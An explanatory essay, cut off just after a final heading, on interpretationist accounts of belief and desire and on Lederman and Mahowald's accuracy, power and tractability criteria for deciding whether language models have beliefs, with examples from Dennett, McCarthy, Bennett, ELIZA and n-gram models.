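# When does an AI system have beliefs and desires? The interpretationist criteria of accuracy, power and tractability

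## What interpretationism says about beliefs and desires

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Philosophers developed the view from the 1970s on, mostly with people in mind, though their early examples included chess-playing computers and thermostats. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the view newly important, because it is often natural to explain what a chatbot writes by what it "thinks" or "wants". In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argued that interpretationists already have a case for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to these models. They judged how well a hypothesis explains behaviour by three criteria: accuracy, power and tractability.

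### Explaining an action

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions "attitudes", meaning mental states directed at how things are or should be. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) defines belief as "the attitude we have when we regard something as true". Most beliefs are ordinary ones that people rarely think about, such as the belief that one has a head. Different attitudes can have the same content, as when one person believes that it will rain, another hopes that it will and a third fears that it will. Beliefs differ from desires in that someone whose belief doesn't match the world has made a mistake, while someone whose desire doesn't match it need not have.

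Suppose a woman sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella when she goes out. The ordinary explanation is that she believes it will rain, believes an umbrella will keep the rain off, and wants to stay dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives roughly this general pattern for such explanations: if someone believes that an action would bring about some outcome, wants that outcome and has no overriding desire against it, she will typically form the intention to act. We can also use the pattern to predict that if the woman finds her umbrella is broken, she will probably look for another one or put on a raincoat.

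An observer cannot predict behaviour from any single attitude in this explanation. A man who believes just as firmly that it will rain, but likes getting wet, leaves his umbrella at home. To explain behaviour this way, the observer therefore has to attribute beliefs and desires together and assume that the person combines them more or less sensibly.

### Dennett's three stances

In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. In *True Believers* (1981), he built an account of belief on these stances.

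Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The strategy always works in principle, but the calculation is hopeless for anything complicated. People often fall back on it when something has gone wrong. *Intentional systems* (Coyne, 2023) gives the example of wet matches that fail to light.

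The design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the alarm hand, without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction holds only while the clock works. To predict what the clock will do when somebody pumps it full of liquid helium, one has to return to physics.

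With the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. ("Intentional" is a technical term here. It comes from "intentionality", the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something, and it covers much more than doing things on purpose.) Dennett gave the procedure step by step:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
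3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. A person who has spent an hour in a room knows where the door is, but does not know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, because she has no interest in it. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the system came to hold it, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is close by, and that he seems to see a snake on it. For desires, the rule is to start with a basic list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence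 of pain, and to add desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to these. Language allows far more specific attributions. Nobody could attribute to a diner a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelet and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy unless the diner had asked for them.

The observer begins by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers that assumption as the case requires. The resulting predictions are often coarse. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and an observer using the intentional stance can identify those few even when unable to predict which one the opponent will choose. Dennett thought that the strategy worked for people almost all the time, for most other mammals most of the time, and to some small degree even for clams and thermostats. He saw the difference between a thermostat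 and a person as one of degree, though an enormous one.

### Davidson, Lewis and the unknown speaker

Another American philosopher, Donald Davidson, came to a similar view through language. He imagined an interpreter trying to understand a speaker of an unfamiliar language without a dictionary or bilingual guide, a task he called radical interpretation. The interpreter can observe, for instance, that the speaker says "es regnet" when it is raining, and can perhaps tell which sentences the speaker holds true. From such evidence the interpreter has to work out both what the words mean and what the speaker believes.

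To work out what the stranger's words mean, the interpreter needs to know what the stranger believes, and vice versa. If the stranger sincerely says "es regnet" under a clear sky, the words may not mean "it is raining", or the stranger may be wrong about the weather, and the interpreter cannot tell which from the utterance alone. Davidson started with the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* accordingly divides charity into principles of coherence and of correspondence. Once the interpreter has provisionally settled the speaker's beliefs in this way, she can treat the fact that the speaker regularly says "es regnet" when it rains as evidence of what the words mean. When she knows enough of the language, she can go back and identify the speaker's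 particular errors. Charity applies to the interpretation as a whole, so it allows for any number of individual mistakes.

Dennett's and Davidson's interpreters work differently. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, a critical study of both philosophers, describes Dennett's as a "Homely Interpreter", who applies the everyday practice of working out what people think, but without making mistakes. Davidson's is closer to a scientist in a completely unfamiliar country, with much more limited data.

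The American philosopher David Lewis asked how the physical facts about a person determine what that person believes, desires and means. In a line that Byrne quotes, Lewis was "not really asking how we could determine these facts". His version of interpretationism therefore adds the question of what makes an interpretation correct, whether or not anyone carries it out.

### One biconditional, two readings

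Lederman and Mahowald take from this tradition the thesis that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation of this kind is thus both sufficient and necessary for having these attitudes. The thesis doesn't explain why the two go together, and it allows two quite different readings.

On one reading, the intentional stance is a method for finding attitudes. Dennett described a realist who thinks having a belief is like having a virus, in that it is an objective internal matter, though an outside observer can often make very good guesses about it. Such a realist can use the intentional stance by treating behaviour as evidence of belief, just as a fever is evidence of infection, but an internal examination could in principle show that the attribution was wrong.

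The other reading is a claim about what it is to have attitudes. Dennett endorsed it, though he called it "perverse". He held that "all there is to being a true believer" is being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by the intentional strategy. To believe some particular thing is to be a system whose best, most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Lederman and Mahowald similarly write that there is "no difference" between asking whether attitudes explain a system's behaviour well and asking whether the system has them. On this reading, there is no further fact to find by examining the system's insides. People can still misjudge whether a system has attitudes, because they can be wrong about which explanations are good. An ancient animist, for example, may have wrongly thought that an apple's desire to fall explained its fall very well.

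Interpretationism, in the sense relevant to language models, is the stronger reading of the biconditional, which takes it as an account of what attitudes are and not only a method for identifying them. On this reading, if we can successfully interpret a chatbot as having beliefs, then it has them. If the biconditional were only a method, that success would be one piece of evidence among others.

Byrne shows that the stronger claim does not follow from the biconditional alone. His version is roughly that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to the person. He supposes that the interpretationist holds this to be true a priori, without empirical investigation, but he denies that it explains what belief consists in. Neither side of the biconditional is obviously more basic than the other, and the right-hand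 side already assumes that the interpreter has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald's formula avoids the second problem because it does not mention an interpreter, but it still needs the extra claim that good explanation is what makes it true that a system has attitudes.

Byrne also objects that some beliefs never show in behaviour. A man walking alone in a forest sees a rabbit, gives no sign of having noticed it, and has forgotten it by the end of his walk. He certainly believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, yet an interpreter who watched his every movement would have no reason to say so. The support for attributing the belief is that he would have mentioned the rabbit if he had met a hunter just afterwards. Byrne replies that an ideal interpreter who may know all such facts about what would have happened no longer resembles anyone who actually interprets other people. This is a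 serious difficulty for a theory that ties belief to an observer's verdict. It is less damaging to the claim about what belief consists in, because there can be a fact about what the walker would have told the hunter even if nobody is in a position to know it. However, the interpretationist does have to count potential behaviour as well as actual behaviour.

### Two other accounts of belief

According to representationalism, having an attitude such as a belief or desire requires an internal state that carries its content and plays the right causal role. When someone reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, her mind stores a representation of that fact, and days later that representation helps cause her to mention it to her daughter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view.

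Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways, such as agreeing when someone else asserts it, relying on it in one's plans, and showing surprise if it turns out to be false. Many recent dispositionalists also include private reactions, such as feeling surprise without showing it. Interpretationists also focus on patterns of action, but consider only behaviour that an outside observer could interpret.

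A case from the encyclopedia shows the contrast with representationalism. An alien named Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody has any idea what is in his head. Interpretationists accept that judgment and require no particular internal structure. Dennett holds that people first find that the intentional strategy works on something and only then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations, which is the reverse of the order a representationalist might expect.

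In practice, only some kinds of internal machinery could make a system behave like a believer. Dennett pointed out that small increases in what a system has to handle tend to multiply the complexity of the machinery it needs, so whatever produces versatile behaviour in a finite brain must be very well organised. He even expected some version of the language of thought hypothesis, on which the brain works with sentence-like symbols, to prove correct. But he regarded this as an empirical bet about how believers work, not as part of the definition of a believer.

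Interpretationism does not require consciousness either. Lederman and Mahowald stress that a system can have attitudes in this sense without feeling anything or being especially intelligent. They note that on many philosophical views, rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs and desires. They are sceptical that language models are conscious, but showing that a chatbot has no experiences would not by itself give an interpretationist a reason to deny that it has beliefs.

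### What a language model is

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the network on a very large amount of mostly human writing. At each point in a text, the network produces its probabilities, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough training, the network gives "Paris" a high probability following "The capital of France is".

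To generate text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is thus the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A network with only this training continues documents, and may well respond to a question by adding more questions. To make it into an assistant, developers typically train it further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The assistant still produces text one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer simply reflect what would come next in the original training text.

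Developers can also connect a model to tools. The model writes a command, for example to search the web, edit a file or run a program. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. In computing, a system that repeats this cycle to complete a task is now commonly called an agent. Its behaviour includes changes to files and websites as well as sentences, so an interpreter has more to explain.

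An interpreter can attribute beliefs to a model, which is the trained network, or to an instance, which is one running conversation or task with that model. A company may run many instances of one model at the same time. The weights usually stay the same during a conversation, so instances differ only in the text each has received and produced, and in the randomness of token sampling. An interpreter might attribute to the model the belief that Paris is the capital of France, since nearly every instance will answer accordingly. If a user tells one instance that their flight leaves at nine, the interpreter could attribute that belief only to that instance.

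Part of Byrne's problem is also easier to handle with instances of an AI system than with people. Nobody can send the walker back into the forest to meet a hunter, but a researcher can start a thousand instances from the same text, change one detail in half of them, and compare what they do.

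## The three criteria and how they are applied

Almost any behaviour can be explained by some set of beliefs and desires. One can explain why a stone lies still by saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there. Interpretationism would be absurd if such explanations counted as good, so the view depends heavily on what it means to explain behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald assess explanations by three criteria, accuracy, power and tractability, and give a rule for combining them.

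### What each criterion measures

An explanation is accurate if its predictions of the system's behaviour are mostly correct. It can be accurate even if the beliefs it attributes to the system are false. In Dennett's example, a man at a bar wrongly believes there is a snake on a stool. If he backs away from the stool, attributing that belief to him correctly predicts his behaviour.

An explanation is powerful if it makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never come about. For example, it might predict what a customer would have done if the shop had been shut. We must also be able to specify these circumstances independently of the explanation, because otherwise a useless explanation could look powerful. "The apple falls whenever it wants to fall" seems to cover many cases, but we can only identify them by waiting to see whether the apple falls. With "the apple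 falls whenever its stalk breaks", we can identify the cases beforehand.

An explanation is tractable if its predictions are easy to derive. Tractability depends on how much work the derivation takes, not on how long the explanation is. It may also depend on who does the work.

An explanation can do well on two of the criteria and badly on the third. The hypothesis that a coin wants to land heads gives an easy prediction for every toss but is wrong about half the time. The hypothesis that a driver stops at red lights is easy to use and nearly always right, but it doesn't predict what she does at home. A complete physical description of the driver and her surroundings would in principle predict her behavior correctly both on the road and at home, but nobody could carry out the calculation.

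Anyone applying the criteria also has to decide how precise a prediction must be. An observer who predicts only that a chess computer will make a legal move will never be wrong. One who uses Dennett's intentional stance to pick out the few reasonable moves is much more likely to be wrong, though less likely than one who names the exact move. Comparing the accuracy of two explanations is therefore fair only if both predict the same thing in the same detail.

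### The rule for combining them

Lederman and Mahowald propose that a hypothesis explains a system's behaviour well if it is good enough on the three criteria taken together, where what counts as "enough" may depend on the alternatives. An explanation need not be excellent on every criterion. For example, explanations of people's behaviour in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and desires often get the details wrong, but they cover an enormous range of situations and take almost no effort to apply. Lederman and Mahowald do not specify how much weight each criterion should have or how good an explanation must be overall.

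In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald held that a hypothesis explained behaviour well, "very roughly", if it offered a sufficiently simpler explanation that made sufficiently accurate predictions in a sufficiently wide array of counterfactual circumstances. This standard already included accuracy and power, but it used simplicity where the final version uses tractability.

The difference matters because a simple theory can be very hard to use. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) gives an extreme example from the game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are. These two rules determine everything that happens on the grid, yet it is possible to build self-reproducing computers out of its cells. McCarthy imagined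 a population of such computers, which he called Life robots, competing and cooperating with one another. Even a robot that knew the rules and the exact starting state of its world could not predict the future by simulation, because the simulation would always run more slowly than the world itself. The two rules therefore do very well on simplicity but poorly on tractability, since they are nearly useless for predicting what another robot will do. McCarthy claimed, while admitting that he had no idea how to prove it, that a successful robot would need to attribute beliefs and purposes to the others and assume that they act accordingly.

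The earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper also required the hypothesis to be that the system has attitudes and is rational. The final version mentions only the attitudes. Other descriptions of interpretationism keep the rationality requirement. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that are suitably interpretable as rational in light of them.

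Dropping rationality allows explanations of foolish behaviour. Suppose a man wants to give up smoking, believes that the cigarette in his hand will make this harder, and lights it anyway, as he does every evening. A friend who knows his habits can predict this. On the final version, the friend's explanation can count as a good one as it stands. On the earlier version, the friend would have to show that the man is rational, perhaps by attributing to him a stronger desire to smoke.

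Dropping the requirement of overall rationality also creates a problem, because rationality helps to make a state recognisable as a belief or desire. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, discusses the philosopher Ned Block's example of a vending machine. In its first state, the machine sells a Coke for a dime. If somebody puts in a nickel, it moves to a second state, in which it sells a Coke for one more nickel. Block called the second state a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel. Bennett objects that this state lacks the most basic feature of a desire, because the machine does not do what it "thinks" will bring it a nickel. Without any requirement on how attitudes combine, anyone could take a successful description of a machine, rename its states "beliefs" and "desires", and claim to have explained its behaviour by attitudes. Interpretationists who follow the final version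 therefore still need some minimal link between what a system believes, wants and does.

### Apples, coffee and ELIZA

Lederman and Mahowald's simplest case is an apple falling from a tree, which we could explain by gravitation or by the apple's desire to reach the ground. Both explanations are easy to use and give the right prediction for an apple whose stalk has just broken. But an apple on a table stays where it is, while an agent that wanted to reach the ground would roll towards the edge. If someone throws the apple upwards, we can use gravitation to predict its path and when it will return, but from the desire we can predict at best that it will come down. The attitude explanation therefore fails because it is not accurate over a wide range of circumstances.

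One could defend the claim that the apple has a desire by adding that the apple doesn't know where the edge of the table is, or that it can't move by itself. Each addition removes a wrong prediction, but after enough of them the hypothesis predicts only what gravitation already predicts, so it becomes accurate only by losing its power.

The same criterion shows why the ancient animist is mistaken about the apple. His case also helps clarify the rule that "enough" may depend on the alternatives. If only the alternatives known to the observer mattered, the animist might well have been right, since he had never heard of gravitation. We can call him mistaken because gravitation is a better explanation only if we include explanations that nobody around him had thought of.

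The opposite verdict applies to a person buying a cup of coffee. We can explain the purchase by her desire for coffee and her belief that buying it is the best way to get it. A complete explanation in terms of her cellular biology would be at least as accurate and would apply to everything she does. But in Lederman and Mahowald's earlier wording, it is much more complex without a sufficiently great gain in accuracy to compensate. The belief-desire explanation also lets us quickly predict what she would do in other circumstances. If the café is closed, she will probably look for another one, and if a colleague hands her a coffee on the way, she will probably not go in. Working out these predictions from her cells would be hopeless. The belief-desire explanation is better here because it is more tractable, but this only settles the case because it is already fairly accurate in a wide range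 of circumstances.

Lederman and Mahowald also consider ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's input for keywords and filled in stock replies, often turning a statement into a question. A user who mentioned her mother might be asked to say more about her family. Some users felt that the program understood them.

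For a few exchanges, the hypothesis that ELIZA believes the user is upset about her mother and wants to hear more predicts the kind of reply she will get. But it also predicts that ELIZA will draw obvious conclusions from what she says and notice if she contradicts herself, and ELIZA does neither. An observer could save the hypothesis by applying it only to the exchanges in which it works, but it would then have very little power. The keyword rules predict the replies more accurately and in every conversation. Someone with the script can also apply them quickly by hand, whereas the rival explanation in the coffee case was too hard to use. ELIZA fails for much the same reason as the apple, although the attitude explanation is far more tempting at first.

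### A worked example with invented numbers

These verdicts are easy because one explanation is much better than the other. In closer cases, the lack of weights for the three criteria starts to matter. Suppose three observers try to predict a simple chess program's moves in the same 100 positions. Each must name the exact move or make no prediction. The numbers that follow are invented.

The first observer uses an attitude explanation, saying that the program wants to win and believes that the pieces are where they are. The second has noticed that when the program has just lost a piece, it always takes one back if it can. The third works through the program's instructions by hand.

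| Explanation | Positions with a prediction | Correct predictions | Time per prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attitudes | 90 | 63 | 15 seconds |
| Habit | 20 | 19 | 3 seconds |
| Instructions | 100 | 100 | 99 minutes |

To compare them, we have to turn each criterion into a score between 0 and 1. We score accuracy as the share of predictions that are correct, power as the share of the 100 positions in which the explanation gives a prediction, and tractability as 1 / (1 + *m*), where *m* is the number of minutes each prediction takes. The attitude explanation scores 63/90 = 0.70 for accuracy, 0.90 for power and 1/1.25 = 0.80 for tractability. The habit scores 0.95, 0.20 and 0.95, and the instructions score 1.00, 1.00 and 0.01.

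The overall score is a weighted average of accuracy, power and tractability. The table shows the result for three choices of weights, with each set of weights listed in that order.

| Weights | Attitudes | Habit | Instructions | Highest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Attitudes |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Instructions |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.51 | Habit |

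Each explanation scores highest under one of the weightings, although the program and the observations are the same throughout. The results also depend on the scoring formulas. If the third observer had a fast computer to work through the instructions, *m* would be close to zero and that explanation would score nearly 1 on all three criteria.

Lederman and Mahowald's rule requires only that the attitude explanation be good enough, not that it come first. If we set the bar at 0.75, the attitude explanation passes under all three weightings, even though it comes first under only one. At 0.85, it fails under all three. So in this example, an interpretationist who uses a fixed bar has less reason to worry about the weights than about where to set the bar. One who thinks that a better rival defeats an explanation has to worry about the weights too. The rule permits either approach, because "enough"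 may depend on the alternatives, and the two approaches can lead to different conclusions about whether the same program has beliefs.

### McCarthy on legitimate and useful attributions

A similar disagreement arose over the thermostat well before language models existed. McCarthy considered it legitimate to describe a machine in mental terms if the description conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered the description useful if it helps people understand how the machine is built, explain or predict what it does, or fix or improve it. Mental terms are most straightforward to apply to machines whose workings we know, but most useful for machines whose workings we know very incompletely.

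McCarthy's reasons for attributing beliefs to a computer program anticipate the criterion of tractability. Even someone with a complete listing of a program may be unable to observe its current state. Simulating the program and its surroundings might be "a billion times too slow", whereas a person might work out the effects of the program's beliefs without using a computer. Attributing beliefs can also lead to general conclusions about the program's behavior that no finite number of simulations could establish. McCarthy called all these reasons epistemological, meaning they come from limits on what we can find out and calculate.

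McCarthy also proposed tests for a good attribution of beliefs. The beliefs should include the more obvious consequences of one another, be as consistent as possible, and change in reasonable ways with new information. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. When two attributions account for the same behaviour, McCarthy preferred the one with fewer beliefs. This last test favours attributing no beliefs to a stone, since such an attribution accounts for everything a stone does.

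McCarthy then applied these tests to a thermostat. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. When it believes the room is too cold or too hot, it sends the furnace a message. He ascribed to it no beliefs about other subjects, such as the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs. McCarthy defended this attribution as legitimate, partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy, but he admitted that nobody needs it to understand a thermostat.

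He found mental vocabulary more useful for his own heating system. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly "believed" the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and failed because a valve was stuck. The vocabulary was quite a good way to organise the possible faults, even though the actual fault was mechanical.

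For McCarthy, an attribution can be legitimate but hardly worth making. Lederman and Mahowald's criteria don't separate legitimacy from usefulness in this way, because how easily an attribution yields predictions is part of what makes it correct. This makes the thermostat an awkward case for them. Explaining its behavior by attitudes is accurate and very easy, and gives a prediction for every room temperature, but covers only one kind of action. Whether that is enough power depends on how much the criteria require. An equally easy alternative is to state the temperatures at which the switch opens and closes.

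### Bennett's single mechanism

Bennett argues that such a rival displaces the attitude explanation altogether. In intentional terms, a thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees. We can instead say that its switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. A single kind of causal chain explains this pattern without reference to goals or beliefs. Bennett concludes that the attitude explanation, however interesting to philosophers, is false.

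His general test, the unity condition, applies to a class of things that a system does. We may explain them by attitudes only if a single attitude explanation covers the whole class and no single mechanistic generalisation does. For example, an animal hunting for food may smell, see or hear its prey, and may respond by running, digging, climbing or keeping still. In every case, the animal perceives evidence that it can get food by doing something, and it moves in a way that is likely to get it. No description of the stimuli and muscle movements alone would group these episodes together. The attitude explanation does, and it supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

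A chameleon catching a fly with its tongue also seems to be pursuing a goal. Suppose we learn that a single mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement, with a few adjustable quantities for distance and direction. Bennett expects most thoughtful people to say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and give up the idea that the chameleon was acting on a belief. He takes this reaction as evidence for his test.

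An animal can have attitudes under this test even though the same laws of physics govern everything it does. Those laws apply equally to its hunting, sleeping and falling, so they don't single out hunting as a class. Similarly, that one network produces all of a language model's replies does not by itself show that the model fails the test. To show that it fails, a critic would need to find a generalisation about its inputs and outputs that covers the same replies as the attitude explanation.

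Bennett answers several objections. Davidson took him to imply that an animal could stop counting as having beliefs when scientists discovered a mechanism. Bennett replies that it depends on whether there is a single mechanism, whether or not anyone knows about it. We need to say the same about the animist. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be acting on beliefs. Bennett agrees if many different sensory clues set off the same movement, because the creature then passes his test. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, he sees no strong intuitive reason to attribute beliefs to the creature. Others worried that we know too little about animals' nervous systems to rule out a single mechanism. Bennett answers that the variety of what a hunting animal perceives and does makes a single mechanism very unlikely.

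We can also use the test to choose between two attitude explanations. A monkey gives a warning cry, and the others climb into the trees. Perhaps the monkey wants them to climb, or wants them to believe there is a leopard nearby. The second explanation credits it with a belief about other monkeys' beliefs, so Bennett requires evidence that the first can't explain. It would be a start if the monkey also gave the cry when every other monkey in earshot was already in a tree, because it couldn't then be trying to make them climb.

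Bennett's test and the three criteria agree about most of these cases, since a single simple mechanism usually provides a rival explanation that is accurate and easy to use. But their reasons differ. Bennett recognises that people may use attitude explanations because they don't know the chemistry, but he writes that "it would be a sad day for belief and desire" if that were the best justification. He wants the explanation to reveal a pattern that mechanistic descriptions miss. Tractability alone can't guarantee this, since an explanation may be easier to use than its rivals only because nobody has found a convenient formula yet. Bennett's condition also comes in degrees, and he doesn't give a threshold either. One mechanism rules attitudes out, thousands make the attitude explanation welcome, and in between he calls it "permissible but not very good".

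### Which beliefs people find explanatory

Philosophers' criteria for a good explanation need not match the ones people use. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) tested what leads people to pick one belief over another when they describe someone's behaviour. In their opening example, Sally empties her fruit basket while looking for her keys. She believes she owns a fruit basket and has lost her keys, but most people would say she thinks the keys might be in the basket.

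The researchers showed 41 participants in the United States animations of a player in a puzzle. The player had to find coloured keys, some hidden in boxes, and use them to open doors on the way to a treasure chest. Participants then ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to make each one. The researchers say they designed 18 scenarios, with three versions of each of six maps, but they also report that each participant completed 21.

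They compared these rankings with a computer model of a roughly rational player. For each statement, the model calculated three quantities:

- Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, given everything the player had done and the observer had seen.
- Informativity was the amount by which the statement would change the probabilities held by a listener who could see the puzzle but had drawn no conclusions from the player's moves.
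- Causal relevance combined two probabilities. One was the probability that the player would have acted differently without the belief, and the other was the probability that the player would act as observed with it. The model also adjusted for how likely the player was to have the belief in the first place.

If a player walks to box 1, for instance, we can explain the walk by saying that it thinks there is a blue key in box 1. Saying that it believes box 2 is empty is a much poorer explanation, even if it is almost certainly true and new to the listener.

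Causal relevance was the single criterion that best matched the participants, with a correlation of 0.81 between the model's average rankings and theirs. Accuracy alone reached 0.36 and informativity alone 0.43, while the two together reached 0.68. Adding accuracy to causal relevance raised the correlation only to 0.82. For comparison, one half of the participants' rankings correlated at 0.94 with the other half's.

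Ying and colleagues deliberately chose only plausible statements, because they expected people to reject false ones. This left accuracy with less to explain, so its low figure does not show that people care little whether an attribution is true. They also fitted the model's weights to the same rankings they used to evaluate it. Causal relevance and the combination of accuracy and informativity often favoured the same statements, so the experiment only partly separates their effects.

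The experiment's terms also differ from Lederman and Mahowald's, even where the words are the same. In the experiment, accuracy is the probability that a statement about a belief is true. In the interpretationist criteria, an explanation's accuracy depends on how often its predictions of behaviour are correct. Informativity measures what a particular listener would learn, whereas power measures the range of circumstances in which an explanation gives predictions. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to tractability.

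Causal relevance is not a separate criterion for Lederman and Mahowald, but power covers part of it. To find out whether the player's belief about box 1 mattered, we can ask where the player would have gone if it had seen that box 1 was empty. A powerful attitude explanation lets us answer that question. It may also include many beliefs that made no difference to this walk, such as the belief that box 2 is empty. An interpretationist can accept these as real beliefs because they help predict what the player would do in other situations, and still agree with the participants that they don't explain why it went to box 1.

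The participants were asked to describe the beliefs of the player, a character in an animation, and could not answer that it had none. The results therefore concern which beliefs people mention once they have adopted an attitude explanation, not what would lead them to give up that explanation for a mechanical one.

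## The case that language models meet the criteria

Suppose a user tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks it to list some of Lu's features. The model might answer that Lu is human, does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Lederman and Mahowald use this exchange to argue that an attitude explanation of a language model's behaviour can do well on all three of their criteria.

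### Two explanations of what a model writes about Lu

The attitude explanation is that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such professors. With this explanation, anyone can predict much of the list without having seen it, as well as answers to questions the user hasn't asked yet. If the user needs someone to read a letter in French, the model will probably suggest Lu. If the user then says that Lu actually works on Chinese history, the model should stop answering as if Lu reads French but still answer as if Lu holds office hours.

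Lederman and Mahowald accept that it is also accurate to say the model produced the list because of its training data, its objective of predicting the next word, and the weights it learned from how words occur together in that data. This explanation covers everything the model writes, but nobody could derive "office hours" from the weights by hand.

A computer can do this, since that is how the model produces its answer. An interpretationist can reply that running the model again is more like asking Lu's colleague a second time than like explaining the first answer. Each run gives one reply to one prompt, and because the program draws tokens at random, the next run may use different words. Attributing a belief to the model lets us predict what its replies are likely to have in common, including replies to prompts nobody has written yet.

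Lederman and Mahowald also ask whether interpretationists might be making the animist's mistake about the apple, calling an explanation good only because they don't know a better one. They think not, because although researchers don't yet know all the details of how language models work, they know what form a full explanation will take, and it won't be easy to use. Methods for studying a network's internal workings typically involve training additional complex models, so Lederman and Mahowald compare the results of these methods to neuroscience, which hasn't led anyone to stop explaining people by their beliefs. This answer addresses only the complete explanation by weights. The theory that replaced the animist's is fairly easy to use, and language models might also have a simpler explanation at some higher level, such as that a model works like a library or is playing a role.

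With older language models, the simple rival does win. An *n*-gram model chooses each word by looking only at the previous *n* − 1 words and at how often each possible next word followed them in its training text. If *n* is 2, it looks at just one word:

P("plays" after "wrote") = occurrences of "wrote plays" / occurrences of "wrote"

Such a model may produce "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". If we explained this by a belief about Shakespeare, we would expect the model not to produce "Shakespeare wrote software". But its last word depends only on "wrote", so it will produce that sentence too if "wrote software" is common enough. The table of counts gives better predictions in every case and takes one look-up per word. No comparable table exists for a modern language model.

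Lu is a small example, and the case for attitudes depends on many like it. Lederman and Mahowald mention research in which models had some success at solving mathematical word problems, tracking objects as they move in a story, and reasoning about social situations. In each case, they argue, we can predict much of what the model writes from what it has read and what follows from that, even though its performance is imperfect or unlike a person's.

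### Invented facts and contradictions

Language models sometimes make things up, or hallucinate. A model might say that Lu teaches at Harvard, although the user never mentioned a university. Attributing this belief to the model can still be useful, because it lets us predict that the model will place Lu's office in Cambridge, where Harvard is. The prediction is just as good even though the belief has no support and may be false.

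Suppose the model next places the office in Chicago, then describes Lu as a chemist, and then denies having heard of Lu. Lederman and Mahowald say that if its answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the belief hypothesis would at some point become too inaccurate or too weak to explain them well. If the model were this inconsistent about everything, interpretationists would deny that it has any beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald don't specify how much inconsistency is too much, and they allow that research on how consistent models are could inform the verdict.

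Short of that point, they treat a model's failures much as we treat some human behavior. We explain shivering and slips of the tongue by biology without concluding that people have no beliefs. Similarly, if a model gets the right answers in a logic test only because it has picked up a misleading statistical pattern, we should explain its answers by its training.

This defence needs a limit, because otherwise one could attribute every success to the model's beliefs and every failure to its training. With people, we can often say beforehand when a biological explanation will be needed instead, for instance when someone is very cold or has not slept. An interpretationist must likewise be able to say which kinds of prompt are likely to make a language model fail. If we can identify the failures only after they happen, the attitude explanation loses power in the same way as the claim that an apple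 falls whenever it wants to.

### A name for something new

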